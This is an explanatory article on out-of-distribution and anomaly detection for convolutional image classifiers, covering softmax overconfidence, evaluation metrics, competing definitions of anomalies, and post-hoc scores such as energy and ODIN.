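# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detection in convolutional networks

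## How a convolutional classifier responds to an unfamiliar image

A convolutional neural network turns an image into numbers by passing small learned filters over it, and a classifier built on such a network uses those numbers to pick one label from a list fixed before training. In use, the classifier will encounter images that fit none of the labels or look unlike anything in the training set, and it will label those too. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to identify images drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Anomaly detection is an older and broader term for identifying any observation that deviates considerably from a stated concept of normality.

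*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs and then shown an airplane. The network, though working normally, outputs "cat" or "dog", possibly with high confidence if the airplane happens to contain features that separate the two animals. Most models rely on what *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes as the closed-world assumption, that test images come from the same distribution as the training images. Images that do are called in-distribution (ID). The airplane violates this assumption, and no step of the network's ordinary computation checks for violations.

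### From pixels to features

Take ResNet-18, the smallest of the networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. It is old, but researchers still use it, and its parts are typical. The input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer holds 64 filters, each a 7-by-7 grid of weights for every colour. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The filter moves two pixels at a time, so it leaves behind a grid of 112 by 112 results, called a feature map. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the operation as

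$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^{\top} x_{i,j},\, 0)$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the image patch centred at position $(i,j)$ and $w_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$. The maximum with zero is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive results and sets negative ones to zero. A filter tuned to slanted edges gives a large number wherever it meets one, and the edge of a wing will do as well as the edge of an ear.

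Between the filter and the ReLU sits batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) proposed in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. It standardises each value $x$ and then rescales it:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. Afterwards they are constants estimated from the training data, so the output for one image depends on that image alone. When the network processes the airplane, it therefore subtracts the average response to cats and dogs and divides by the spread of those responses. Yang and colleagues cite work that attributes abnormally high activations on OOD images, and some of the resulting overconfidence, to the use of training statistics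 on these images.

Sixteen more convolutional layers follow. Their filters take the previous layer's feature maps as input instead of pixels, so each filter covers a larger part of the original image. Shortcut connections add the input of each pair of layers to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The maps become smaller and more numerous, and the last layer produces 512 maps of 7 by 7.

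Older networks fed all of these values into large fully connected layers. That was expensive: by the count in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), even the modest VGG-11 needed a matrix of 25,088 by 4,096 weights at this point, almost 400 megabytes. Lin and colleagues replaced the step with global average pooling, which has no weights at all. It takes the mean of each map,

$$h_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} f_{i,j,k}$$

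and in ResNet-18 this leaves 512 numbers, the feature vector $h$. These are the "features" that many detectors use. Averaging makes the vector less sensitive to where an object stands in the picture, as Lin and colleagues intended. It also dilutes anything small. If a scratch on a machine part raises one map at a single one of its 49 positions, the average moves by only a forty-ninth of that rise.

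### From features to probabilities

One linear layer turns the features into a raw score, or logit, for each class $c$: $z_c = w_c^{\top} h + b_c$, with a learned weight vector $w_c$ and a learned constant $b_c$. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

For any image, every $p_c$ is positive and together they sum to one, because the denominator is the sum of the numerators. The known classes therefore receive all of the probability, leaving none for "neither".

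With two classes the formula reduces to $p_{\text{cat}} = 1/(1 + e^{-(z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}})})$, so the probability depends only on the gap between the logits. If a clear photograph of a cat gives logits of 9 for cat and 5 for dog, the probability of "cat" is 0.98. If the airplane gives −3 and −7, which one might read as weak evidence for either animal, the probability of "cat" is still 0.98 because the gap is still 4. The closest the output can come to "neither" is an even split, but a blurred photograph that could show either animal also produces an even split. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects published warnings on this point going back to 2016, including the view that softmax output reliably captures only the ambiguity between classes, not the model's lack of knowledge.

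Even splits are uncommon. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the rapid growth of the exponential function in the softmax. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits gives the larger one a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives it 0.88. When they fed random noise to a fully connected classifier of handwritten digits, the mean probability of the predicted digit was 91%. Their convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaged 77% on noise and 72% on photographs of scenes, where an even split would have given each class 10%.

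Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, however a ReLU network was trained, its largest softmax probability tends to 1 as almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there, after which the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$. They note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. They therefore scaled up noise images until a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence (the median factor was 8.1) and then forced the pixels back into the valid range. Confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of these images, which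 shows that such images exist, though a camera is unlikely to produce one.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets, seven of them images, with ordinary shifts such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions drifted on average towards the constant answer that would minimise training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this answer is the share of each class in the training labels, so half and half for a balanced cat-dog set. They explain that the weights of the later layers respond mainly to the few feature directions that training images occupy. Unfamiliar images fall partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the learned constants dominate the output.

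The two results are compatible, since one concerns inputs scaled without limit and the other concerns averages over realistic datasets. But the second is less reassuring than it may look, because Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and set up the problem so that the correct label was still one of the network's classes, which is not true of the airplane. Typically, confidence falls on unfamiliar images but stays too high for a user to recognise as doubt. In one of Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, for example, the top probability averaged 0.949 on the network's own test images and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes.

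### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detection score assigns each image $x$ a number $s(x)$, where a higher number means the image is more likely to be in-distribution (ID). The score can be computed from the network's features or logits, and the simplest example is the largest softmax probability. The detector accepts an image if its score reaches a threshold and flags it otherwise. A false alarm is an ID image that the detector flags, and a miss is an out-of-distribution (OOD) image that it accepts. Raising the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

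Here are ten invented scores for a cat-dog classifier.

| Image | Origin | Score | OOD images with a lower score | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, front view | ID | 0.99 | 5 | accept | accept |
| Dog on grass | ID | 0.97 | 5 | accept | accept |
| Airplane | OOD | 0.96 | – | accept (miss) | accept (miss) |
| Dog, side view | ID | 0.94 | 4 | accept | accept |
| Cat on a sofa | ID | 0.88 | 4 | accept | accept |
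| Fox | OOD | 0.81 | – | flag | accept (miss) |
| Teapot | OOD | 0.70 | – | flag | accept (miss) |
| Cat in the dark | ID | 0.62 | 2 | flag (false alarm) | accept |
| Truck | OOD | 0.58 | – | flag | flag |
| Random noise | OOD | 0.53 | – | flag | flag |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score ranks ID images above OOD images, without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one ID image and one OOD image. The ID image scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80.

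FPR@95 fixes the threshold first. It is the share of OOD images that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. With only five ID images the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.62 or below, and three of the five OOD images get through: 60%. (The name stands for "false positive rate". The convention in this field treats ID as the positive class, so a "false positive" is a miss and not, as one would expect from an alarm, a false alarm.)

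AUROC and FPR@95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Removing the cat in the dark raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 and lowers FPR@95 from 60% to 20%, because the threshold no longer has to be low enough to accept that one ID image. The measures also differ for real detectors. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, Hein and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.850, which looks respectable, but an FPR@95 of 0.783, which means that a threshold accepting 95% of the familiar images would also accept more than three quarters of the unfamiliar ones.

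Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how common OOD images are, though this strongly affects how useful a detector is in practice. Suppose 10 images in 10,000 are OOD and the detector has an FPR@95 of 60%. At that threshold, it raises about 500 false alarms and catches four of the ten OOD images. Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is far rarer than the other, and also reported a measure based on precision.

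### What a detector is for, and where the idea came from

A flag is useful only if the system acts on it. The system may refuse to label the image, alert a person such as a driver or doctor, or save the image for future training. A food classifier, for example, should refuse to label a selfie. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports how much the second option can reduce errors on familiar images. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 7.1% of its test images. With a threshold on how spread out the softmax probabilities were, set using 1,000 labelled images, the system accepted 84.8% of the predictions, and 2.05% of those were wrong. The rest would go to a person or a slower model. The experiment covers one training run and tests only ordinary mistakes on clean images, so it doesn't show how well the system handles unfamiliar ones.

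The idea of declining to answer is much older than deep learning. Gogulapati traces it to Chow's work on a reject option in pattern recognition, and statisticians had studied outliers and anomalies for decades before anyone applied the question to deep networks. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), Bendale and Boult objected that deep networks assume a closed set of classes. They found that a threshold on the softmax probability helped somewhat but did not stop networks from confidently labeling "fooling images", which mean nothing to a person.

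Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" in an October 2016 preprint and showed how to evaluate such detectors, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Earlier studies had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead used public datasets, training on one and taking the unfamiliar images from another, and proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline. Within a year, Liang, Li and Srikant claimed to have beaten that baseline in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), cutting FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% in their main result.

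## What counts as an anomaly or an out-of-distribution input

Hendrycks and Gimpel counted an image as OOD if it came from a different dataset than the training images. This makes a test easy to set up, but in actual use, images don't come labeled by dataset, so someone has to decide which ones a detector should flag. Researchers have defined an anomalous or OOD input in three ways, as one that would be rare among normal data, one that comes from a different source or shows a different kind of object, or one that the classifier gets wrong. An airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier would normally meet all three definitions, but a cat photographed in the dark may meet only some of them.

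### Low density

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, describe normal data by a probability distribution with density $p^+(x)$ and define the set of anomalies as

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a point has low density when few normal inputs fall near it. To set the threshold, one chooses a small share $\alpha$ of normal inputs that the detector may flag, and then finds the smallest region that contains at least $1-\alpha$ of the probability. Everything outside that region is an anomaly. For a standard bell curve and an $\alpha$ of 5%, the region runs from −1.96 to 1.96. The threshold behind FPR@95 allows the same share of false alarms.

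The definition is useful only if normal data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. This assumption does not require normal data to have hard limits. A bell curve, for example, extends indefinitely in both directions, but 95% of its probability lies in an interval less than four standard deviations wide. The assumption also does not require anomalies to cluster. It is plausible for photographs because almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like static and only a tiny fraction looks like a cat.

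In most applications nobody knows $p^+$, so researchers estimate it from examples, which may themselves include anomalies. A factory's photographs of "good" parts may include some parts made by a machine that had already begun to wear. The more such photographs there are, the more they distort the estimated boundary of normality.

Some researchers distinguish anomalies, outliers and novelties, and Ruff and colleagues illustrate the difference with cats. If the normal distribution consists of cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed, is an outlier because it is improbable but still a cat. A newly created breed is a novelty because the distribution of cats has changed. An anomaly may be what the user is looking for, while people often discard outliers as measurement errors, and a novelty means the model needs updating. Ruff and colleagues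 call all three anomalies because they all lie where the density is low and essentially the same methods find them.

Researchers also sort anomalies by what makes them unusual. A point anomaly is unusual by itself, like a picture of a damaged product. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its setting. For example, a mean daily temperature below freezing is normal in Antarctica but not in the Amazon rainforest. The density of normal data is then conditional on the context $t$, written $p^+(x \mid t)$. A group anomaly is a set of related inputs that is unusual as a whole, such as a series of similar attacks on a computer network. A detector that scores one image at a time, from its pixels alone, will miss contextual and group anomalies if the individual images look ordinary.

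Anomalies in images also differ by level. A sensory anomaly affects low-level features such as edges and texture, like a cut in a carpet. A semantic anomaly affects what the image shows, like a dog among cats, and can be hard to detect from pixel values. In one illustration by Ruff and colleagues, a white cat is closer to a dog, pixel by pixel, than to the other cats. To find the dog, a detector needs a representation that groups the cats together and separates them from the dog. However, changing the representation also changes the density, which is a problem for a definition of anomalies based on density.

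### How density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a measurement $x$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere in that range, so by density no value is more anomalous than any other. If we record $y = x^2$ instead, we keep the same information, since taking the square root recovers $x$, but squaring pushes small values together and spreads large ones apart. The density of $y$ is $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, which is highest near 0. If we record $\sqrt{x}$, the density is highest near 1.

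| Value of $x$ | Density when recording $x$ | Density when recording $x^2$ | Density when recording $\sqrt{x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.81 | 1 | 0.62 | 1.8 |

A detector that flags the least dense 5% would flag values of $x$ above 0.95 in the squared version and below 0.05 in the square-root version. Similar transformations occur in real images, since image files usually store brightness on a curve that resembles a square root rather than in proportion to the light.

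Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how far the problem goes. Under an invertible change of coordinates $f$, the density becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x^{\top}}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$, and stretching lowers the density. Under weak conditions, any given distribution has an $f$ that makes it uniform, so that all points have the same density. Another $f$, which alters only one coordinate, can rank the points by density in almost any order, including the reverse of the original. With two or more dimensions, some $f$ can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. These problems occur even when the density is known perfectly, so better estimation would not help.

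The same results show that a more refined test, which flags inputs whose density is unusually far from the average in either direction, also fails. The average density and an input's distance from it change with the coordinates too. The test is motivated by the fact that in high dimensions, most of a bell-shaped distribution lies in a thin shell far from its peak, so the densest point is not a typical one.

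Le Lan and Dinh suggest that the representation of data is more often an accident of camera settings, image processing and resizing than a deliberate distortion. In one example using ordinary RGB colour values, they generated 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black, with about one in a thousand white and one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. The shades of black occupy a volume of colour space a thousand times larger than white does, so dividing probability by volume gives black and white the same density, roughly 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001 and is the only anomaly. Flagging it is defensible because it was the rarest colour, but the white pixels, which a person would pick out, score no lower than the black around them.

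One remedy is to score each point by the ratio of two densities, $p_X(x)/p_{\text{BG}}(x)$, where the background density $p_{\text{BG}}$ describes where one expects anomalies to fall. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. This method requires a guess about what anomalies look like, but so does plain density scoring, which is equivalent to using a uniform background. Ruff and colleagues likewise observe that several standard methods implicitly assume that anomalies are equally likely everywhere in the input space. That assumption depends on the choice of coordinates, because a distribution that is uniform in $x$ is not uniform in $x^2$.

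One can resist this argument by assuming that normal images and anomalies never overlap, since the true density of every anomaly is then zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh cite a contemporaneous paper that makes this assumption and therefore attributes the failures of real detectors to poor density estimates. They reply that adding even slight random noise to the images would make the two distributions overlap, and that in general nobody knows whether anomalies lie entirely outside the normal distribution. The low-density definition therefore picks out a definite set of images only once someone has justified a representation or a background.

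### A different source or a different label

Most researchers who work on image classifiers define an out-of-distribution input by where the image came from and what it shows. They treat a dataset as a sample from a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of images $X$ and labels $Y$, and distinguish two ways that distribution can change.

Covariate shift is a change in how the images look that does not change their correct labels. Formally, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. A cat-dog classifier trained on photographs encounters covariate shift when it receives sketches of cats or photographs taken in fog. Semantic shift is a change in what the images show. In the strict version, the new labels do not overlap with the training labels, as when the cat-dog classifier receives images of foxes and airplanes.

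Researchers agree on such examples more than on the formulas. For Yang and colleagues, a shift in the labels automatically brings a shift in the images. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines semantic shift as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ while $P(X)$ stays the same. For photographs, this can only hold approximately, since a set of foxes does not look like a set of cats. A change in $P(Y)$ alone would be too broad a criterion, because raising the share of cats from 50% to 80% changes the label distribution but leaves every image as familiar as before.

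Yang and colleagues used the two kinds of shift to organise five research areas that had developed largely in isolation.

| Task | What is normal | What the system must flag | Does it also classify normal inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | A concept fixed in advance and treated as one whole | Covariate shift (sensory version) or new classes (semantic version) | No |
| Novelty detection | One or more training classes, treated as one whole | Images from no training class, often kept for later learning | No |
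| Open-set recognition | Several training classes | Images from no training class | Yes |
| OOD detection | The training distribution, usually meaning its set of labels | Usually images whose label is outside that set | Yes, with some exceptions among density-based methods |
| Outlier detection | The majority of a given collection | Items that differ markedly from the rest, for either reason | No |

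Handwritten digits illustrate the differences. An anomaly detector might learn the digit 3 and flag every other digit. A novelty detector could learn 0 to 5 and flag 6 to 9. Open-set recognition can use the same split, but the system must also classify images of the six known digits. In OOD detection, researchers usually take the unfamiliar images from another dataset. An outlier detector has no separate training phase. It receives a single set of images, mostly 3s, and flags those that differ from the rest.

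Researchers define these terms differently. Yang and colleagues regard novelty detection as the same task as semantic anomaly detection, and say that open-set recognition and OOD detection address the same problem with different testing traditions. Open-set researchers also discourage the use of extra training data, which OOD researchers often allow. Wang and colleagues instead associate open-set recognition with semantic shift and OOD detection with covariate shift. The way the tests are built partly supports this distinction. An open-set test splits one dataset by class, so the style of the images stays much the same, whereas an OOD test brings in a second dataset and can change both the objects and the style. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, methods that did well on one field's tests generally did well on the other's. Ruff and colleagues call a dog among cats an anomaly, but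 in Yang and colleagues' scheme it would be a novelty because it belongs to a new class.

Whether a shift is semantic or covariate also depends on how one describes the classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, imagine a classifier trained to separate dogs from vehicles and then shown a cat. The labels are "dog" and "vehicle", so the cat belongs to a new class and the shift is semantic. But every animal in the training set was a dog, so the network may equally well have learned to separate animals from vehicles. In that case the cat is a new kind of animal within a known class, and the shift is covariate. Both rules label every training image correctly, so the training images can't be used to choose between them, but the classifier's purpose might be. Grouping the cat with the dogs is correct if a farm vehicle uses the classifier to brake for any animal, but wrong if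 a city uses it to count dogs.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on medical and industrial images and classed ink as covariate or semantic shift depending on the classifier's labels. Pen marks in photographs of skin were classed as covariate shift, because a lesion beside a pen mark is still either benign or malignant. They classed ink on metal nuts as semantic shift, because the labels were types of defect and ink was a defect the classifier had not seen.

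Real lists of labels bring further ambiguities. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, includes "ice cream", and the larger collection it comes from includes "frozen dessert". "Frozen dessert" is not an ImageNet-1K class, but its pictures may well show ice cream. Violins and violas are separate classes that people can hardly tell apart unless they see them side by side. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed such cases, partly by hand, when they built a test set of new classes. Anyone who defines OOD by labels has to make similar decisions, and different ones would change a detector's error rate.

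### Inputs that the model gets wrong

A user who relies on a classifier for safety may care less about where an image came from than about whether the prediction is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of inputs that it classifies correctly,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

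where $\Omega(x)$ is the true label. An ideal monitor accepts everything inside this set and rejects everything outside it. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose the same target. It depends on the model: a second network trained on the same images will probably make different mistakes, and then it has a different scope.

Guérin and colleagues consider the term "OOD" ambiguous, and they show why by brightening the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. A ResNet-34 classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. It is unclear at what brightness the images stop being ID. If those at factor 2 are OOD, a perfect OOD detector would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one. If they are ID, it would let through all the wrong predictions, about a fifth of the total. Counting even the original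 test images as ID is a convention, because strictly speaking, Guérin and colleagues argue, only the training images are unambiguously ID. They cite evidence that new images in such high-dimensional spaces almost never lie between the training images.

A classifier can label an image correctly or incorrectly whether the image is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). The table gives one example of each combination for a CIFAR-10 classifier, treating images with a brightness factor of 4 as OOD.

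| | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **ID** | An unaltered cat, labelled "cat". Both ideal detectors accept it. | An unaltered frog with the wrong label. An ideal OOD detector accepts it; an ideal scope detector rejects it. |
| **OOD** | A strongly brightened cat, still labelled "cat". An ideal OOD detector rejects it; an ideal scope detector accepts it. | A dinosaur, whatever the label. Both reject it. |

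Accepting the frog lets through an error that could be dangerous, while rejecting the brightened cat only discards a correct prediction. Rejecting an input from a new class never discards a correct prediction, because the classifier has no correct label to give it. Guérin and colleagues also report experiments in which very good OOD results gave a false impression of safety.

Averly and Chao use their definition to explain earlier disagreements. Some researchers tried to accept all ID images and reject all covariate-shifted ones, which would be right for a classifier that never errs on the former and always errs on the latter. Others tried to accept both, which would be right for a classifier that never errs on either. Real classifiers fall somewhere in between. The definition also changes the threshold. The usual FPR@95 threshold accepts 95% of all ID images, while Averly and Chao's accepts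 95% of the ID images that the classifier gets right. Since misclassified ID images usually score lower, Averly and Chao's threshold can be higher and reject more images of new classes.

Correctness is also an imperfect criterion, because a prediction can be right by luck. A cat-dog classifier that guesses at random on pitch-dark photographs will be right about half the time, and the formula counts those photographs as in scope, though no sensible user would rely on the classifier there. Guérin and colleagues mention that one could avoid this by calling a set of images OOD if accuracy on it falls below a level chosen by the user. But a detector has to classify images one at a time, and this definition applies only to sets.

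The formula also requires a true label. Guérin and colleagues call their definition unambiguous, but they ask whether a heavily brightened image of a dog still shows a dog. If nobody can tell, nobody can say whether the classifier was right. Similarly, whether the dog-vehicle classifier is wrong to label the cat "dog" depends on what that label is meant to cover.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky distinguish failure detection, which looks for the classifier's errors, from new-class detection, which collects unfamiliar objects so that the classifier can learn them later. Errors are the wrong thing to look for in new-class detection, because an error can involve a class the classifier already has. If it has a class for cats but not for foxes, a misclassified cat helps little, while a fox is a useful example of a new class.

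### Whether to flag covariate shift

Researchers who define OOD by labels and those who define it by the model's errors agree that a detector should flag new classes, but they disagree about whether it should flag objects from known classes that look different from the training data.

The argument against flagging covariate-shifted inputs is that classifiers are supposed to cope with them. Researchers in domain generalisation try to make classifiers accurate on new styles and conditions, and a detector that rejected every foggy photograph would reject images that such a classifier could label correctly. Yang and colleagues accordingly treat semantic shift as the main concern of OOD detection and call the detection of covariate shift controversial. Wang and colleagues describe a tension between robustness to a shift and detecting it, and propose a metric, Outlier-Aware Accuracy, that is meant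 to account for both.

The case for flagging inputs with covariate shift is that accuracy often falls on them, and that in some settings avoiding errors matters more than answering every input. Yang and colleagues give the examples of medical images, privacy-sensitive applications and game-playing systems not designed to work outside their training environment. In a recent medical example, Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts, and treated photographs with ink or charts as OOD. Such artefacts don't change the correct diagnosis, but they can make the classifier less accurate, and they can be detected only from the image because the accompanying medical data do not mention them. Labelling these photographs as OOD is also practical, because a nurse can see the ink, whereas finding out that the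 classifier was wrong may take a biopsy.

Photographs altered by lighting and camera settings are difficult to classify as all ID or all OOD. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and rephotographed them under different lighting and with different sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture settings. This produced 202,000 images, some of which had lost essential visual features. They computed three detection scores, including the largest softmax probability, using EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional classifier. The original photographs and a set of unfamiliar textures received clearly different scores, but the new photographs' scores were spread over the whole range. If all the new photographs count as ID, those with low scores become false alarms, and if they all count as OOD, those with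 high scores become misses.

Baek and colleagues conclude that the label should depend on whether the particular model classifies the image correctly. The spread of scores shows that a detector's measured error rate can depend heavily on how the tester labels covariate shift. It does not by itself establish their conclusion, because a low score is not the same as a wrong prediction, and photographs of a screen only partly substitute for photographs of real objects.

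Yang and colleagues mention a definition loose enough for both positions: OOD inputs are those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". New classes fall under "cannot", and covariate shift falls under "does not want to" if the people responsible for the system decide so. A hospital might decide this for photographs with ink on them, while the maker of a photo-sorting app probably would not. Safety engineers record such decisions in an operating domain, a description of the conditions in which a system may run. Anthony and colleagues say they define OOD by working rules like these rather than a fixed quantitative boundary, since anyone who could draw that boundary in advance would already have a perfect detector. This seems the most honest approach, but it means that error rates measured under different rules are not comparable.

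### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an image that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog".

Under the low-density definition, the altered image may or may not be an anomaly. It lies very close to an ordinary photograph, but density can change sharply over a short distance and also depends on the choice of coordinates. The image still shows a cat, so it is an example of covariate shift, and Yang and colleagues classify adversarial examples this way. A detector of new classes should therefore accept it, while a sensory anomaly detector should flag it.

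Guérin and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as a separate notion of OOD in the literature, distinguished from ordinary covariate shift by malicious intent and imperceptible changes. They note that it is unclear whether changing random pixels would count as an attack, even though it might cause a few extra errors. Under the model-scope definition, the attacker's intent is irrelevant. An altered image of a cat is outside the scope if the classifier labels it a dog, and inside if the attack fails.

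## Detecting unfamiliar images from the classifier's outputs

The simplest detectors use numbers that the classifier already computes. They are called post-hoc detectors because they work on a trained classifier without retraining it, and most require almost no extra computation. They differ in how they turn the logits into a score and in whether they alter the features first.

### Softmax probability, largest logit and energy

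Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest $p_c$ among the classifier's $K$ classes. The maximum logit score skips the softmax and takes the largest logit $z_c$. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits in a "log-sum-exp":

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c p_c, \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = \max_c z_c, \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

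In physics, free energy has the opposite sign from the score, so low energy corresponds to a high score. Three sets of logits show how the scores differ.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0005 |
| (5, −3, −4) | 0.9995 | 5 | 5.0005 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0.3333 | 5 | 6.0986 |

The first two rows have the same gaps between logits, so softmax gives them the same probabilities, but their energy scores are about 10 and 5. The maximum logit separates these two rows equally well. It differs from energy in the third row, where an even split gives a higher energy score than the confident prediction with the same maximum logit. The energy score can exceed the maximum logit by at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

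The three scores satisfy $\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{logit}} - S_{\text{energy}}$. Liu and colleagues argue that familiar images tend to have both a high maximum logit and a high energy score, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a photograph of a house number get softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 from the same network, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

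Training gives some reason to expect higher energy scores on familiar images. A training step pushes the correct logit up and the others down. If the logits are treated as directly adjustable, this raises their log-sum-exp whenever the correct class already has more than half of the probability. Liu and colleagues' description of the energy score as aligned with the probability density of the images is too strong for an ordinary classifier. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy score but not the training loss, so the loss doesn't force the score to follow the density. Even a perfect density would depend on the coordinates chosen to represent the images.

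Liu and colleagues tested how well a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 could flag images from six other datasets. Using energy instead of softmax reduced the average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On photographs of textures, energy had a better FPR@95 (52.8% against 59.3%) but a worse AUROC (0.852 against 0.885). Which score does better also depends on the network. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, tested ImageNet classifiers on five OOD datasets. With ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, energy had a much lower FPR@95 than softmax (50.3% against 78.1%), but with Swin-B, a transformer, it had a much higher one (78.5% against 61.3%).

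### ODIN and gradient scores

ODIN, the method with which Liang, Li and Srikant claimed to beat the softmax baseline, changes both the softmax and the image. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$,

$$p_c(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

and moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the predicted class $\hat{c}$ more probable:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{c}}(x; T)\big)$$

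The classifier first processes the original image to find $\hat{c}$. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which determines the direction to move each pixel. The classifier processes the altered image, and the detection score is the largest $p_c(x'; T)$. Liang and colleagues expected the change to raise the confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

At a temperature of 1, the top softmax probability depends mostly on how far the top logit is above the next-highest ones. At a very high temperature, the ranking of images by this probability depends on the gap between the top logit and the average of all the logits. For example, logits of (10, 4, 4) give a slightly higher probability than (10, 5, −20) at $T = 1$ (0.995 against 0.993), but the order reverses at $T = 1000$. Logits of (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) give the same probability at every temperature because the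 gaps between the logits are the same.

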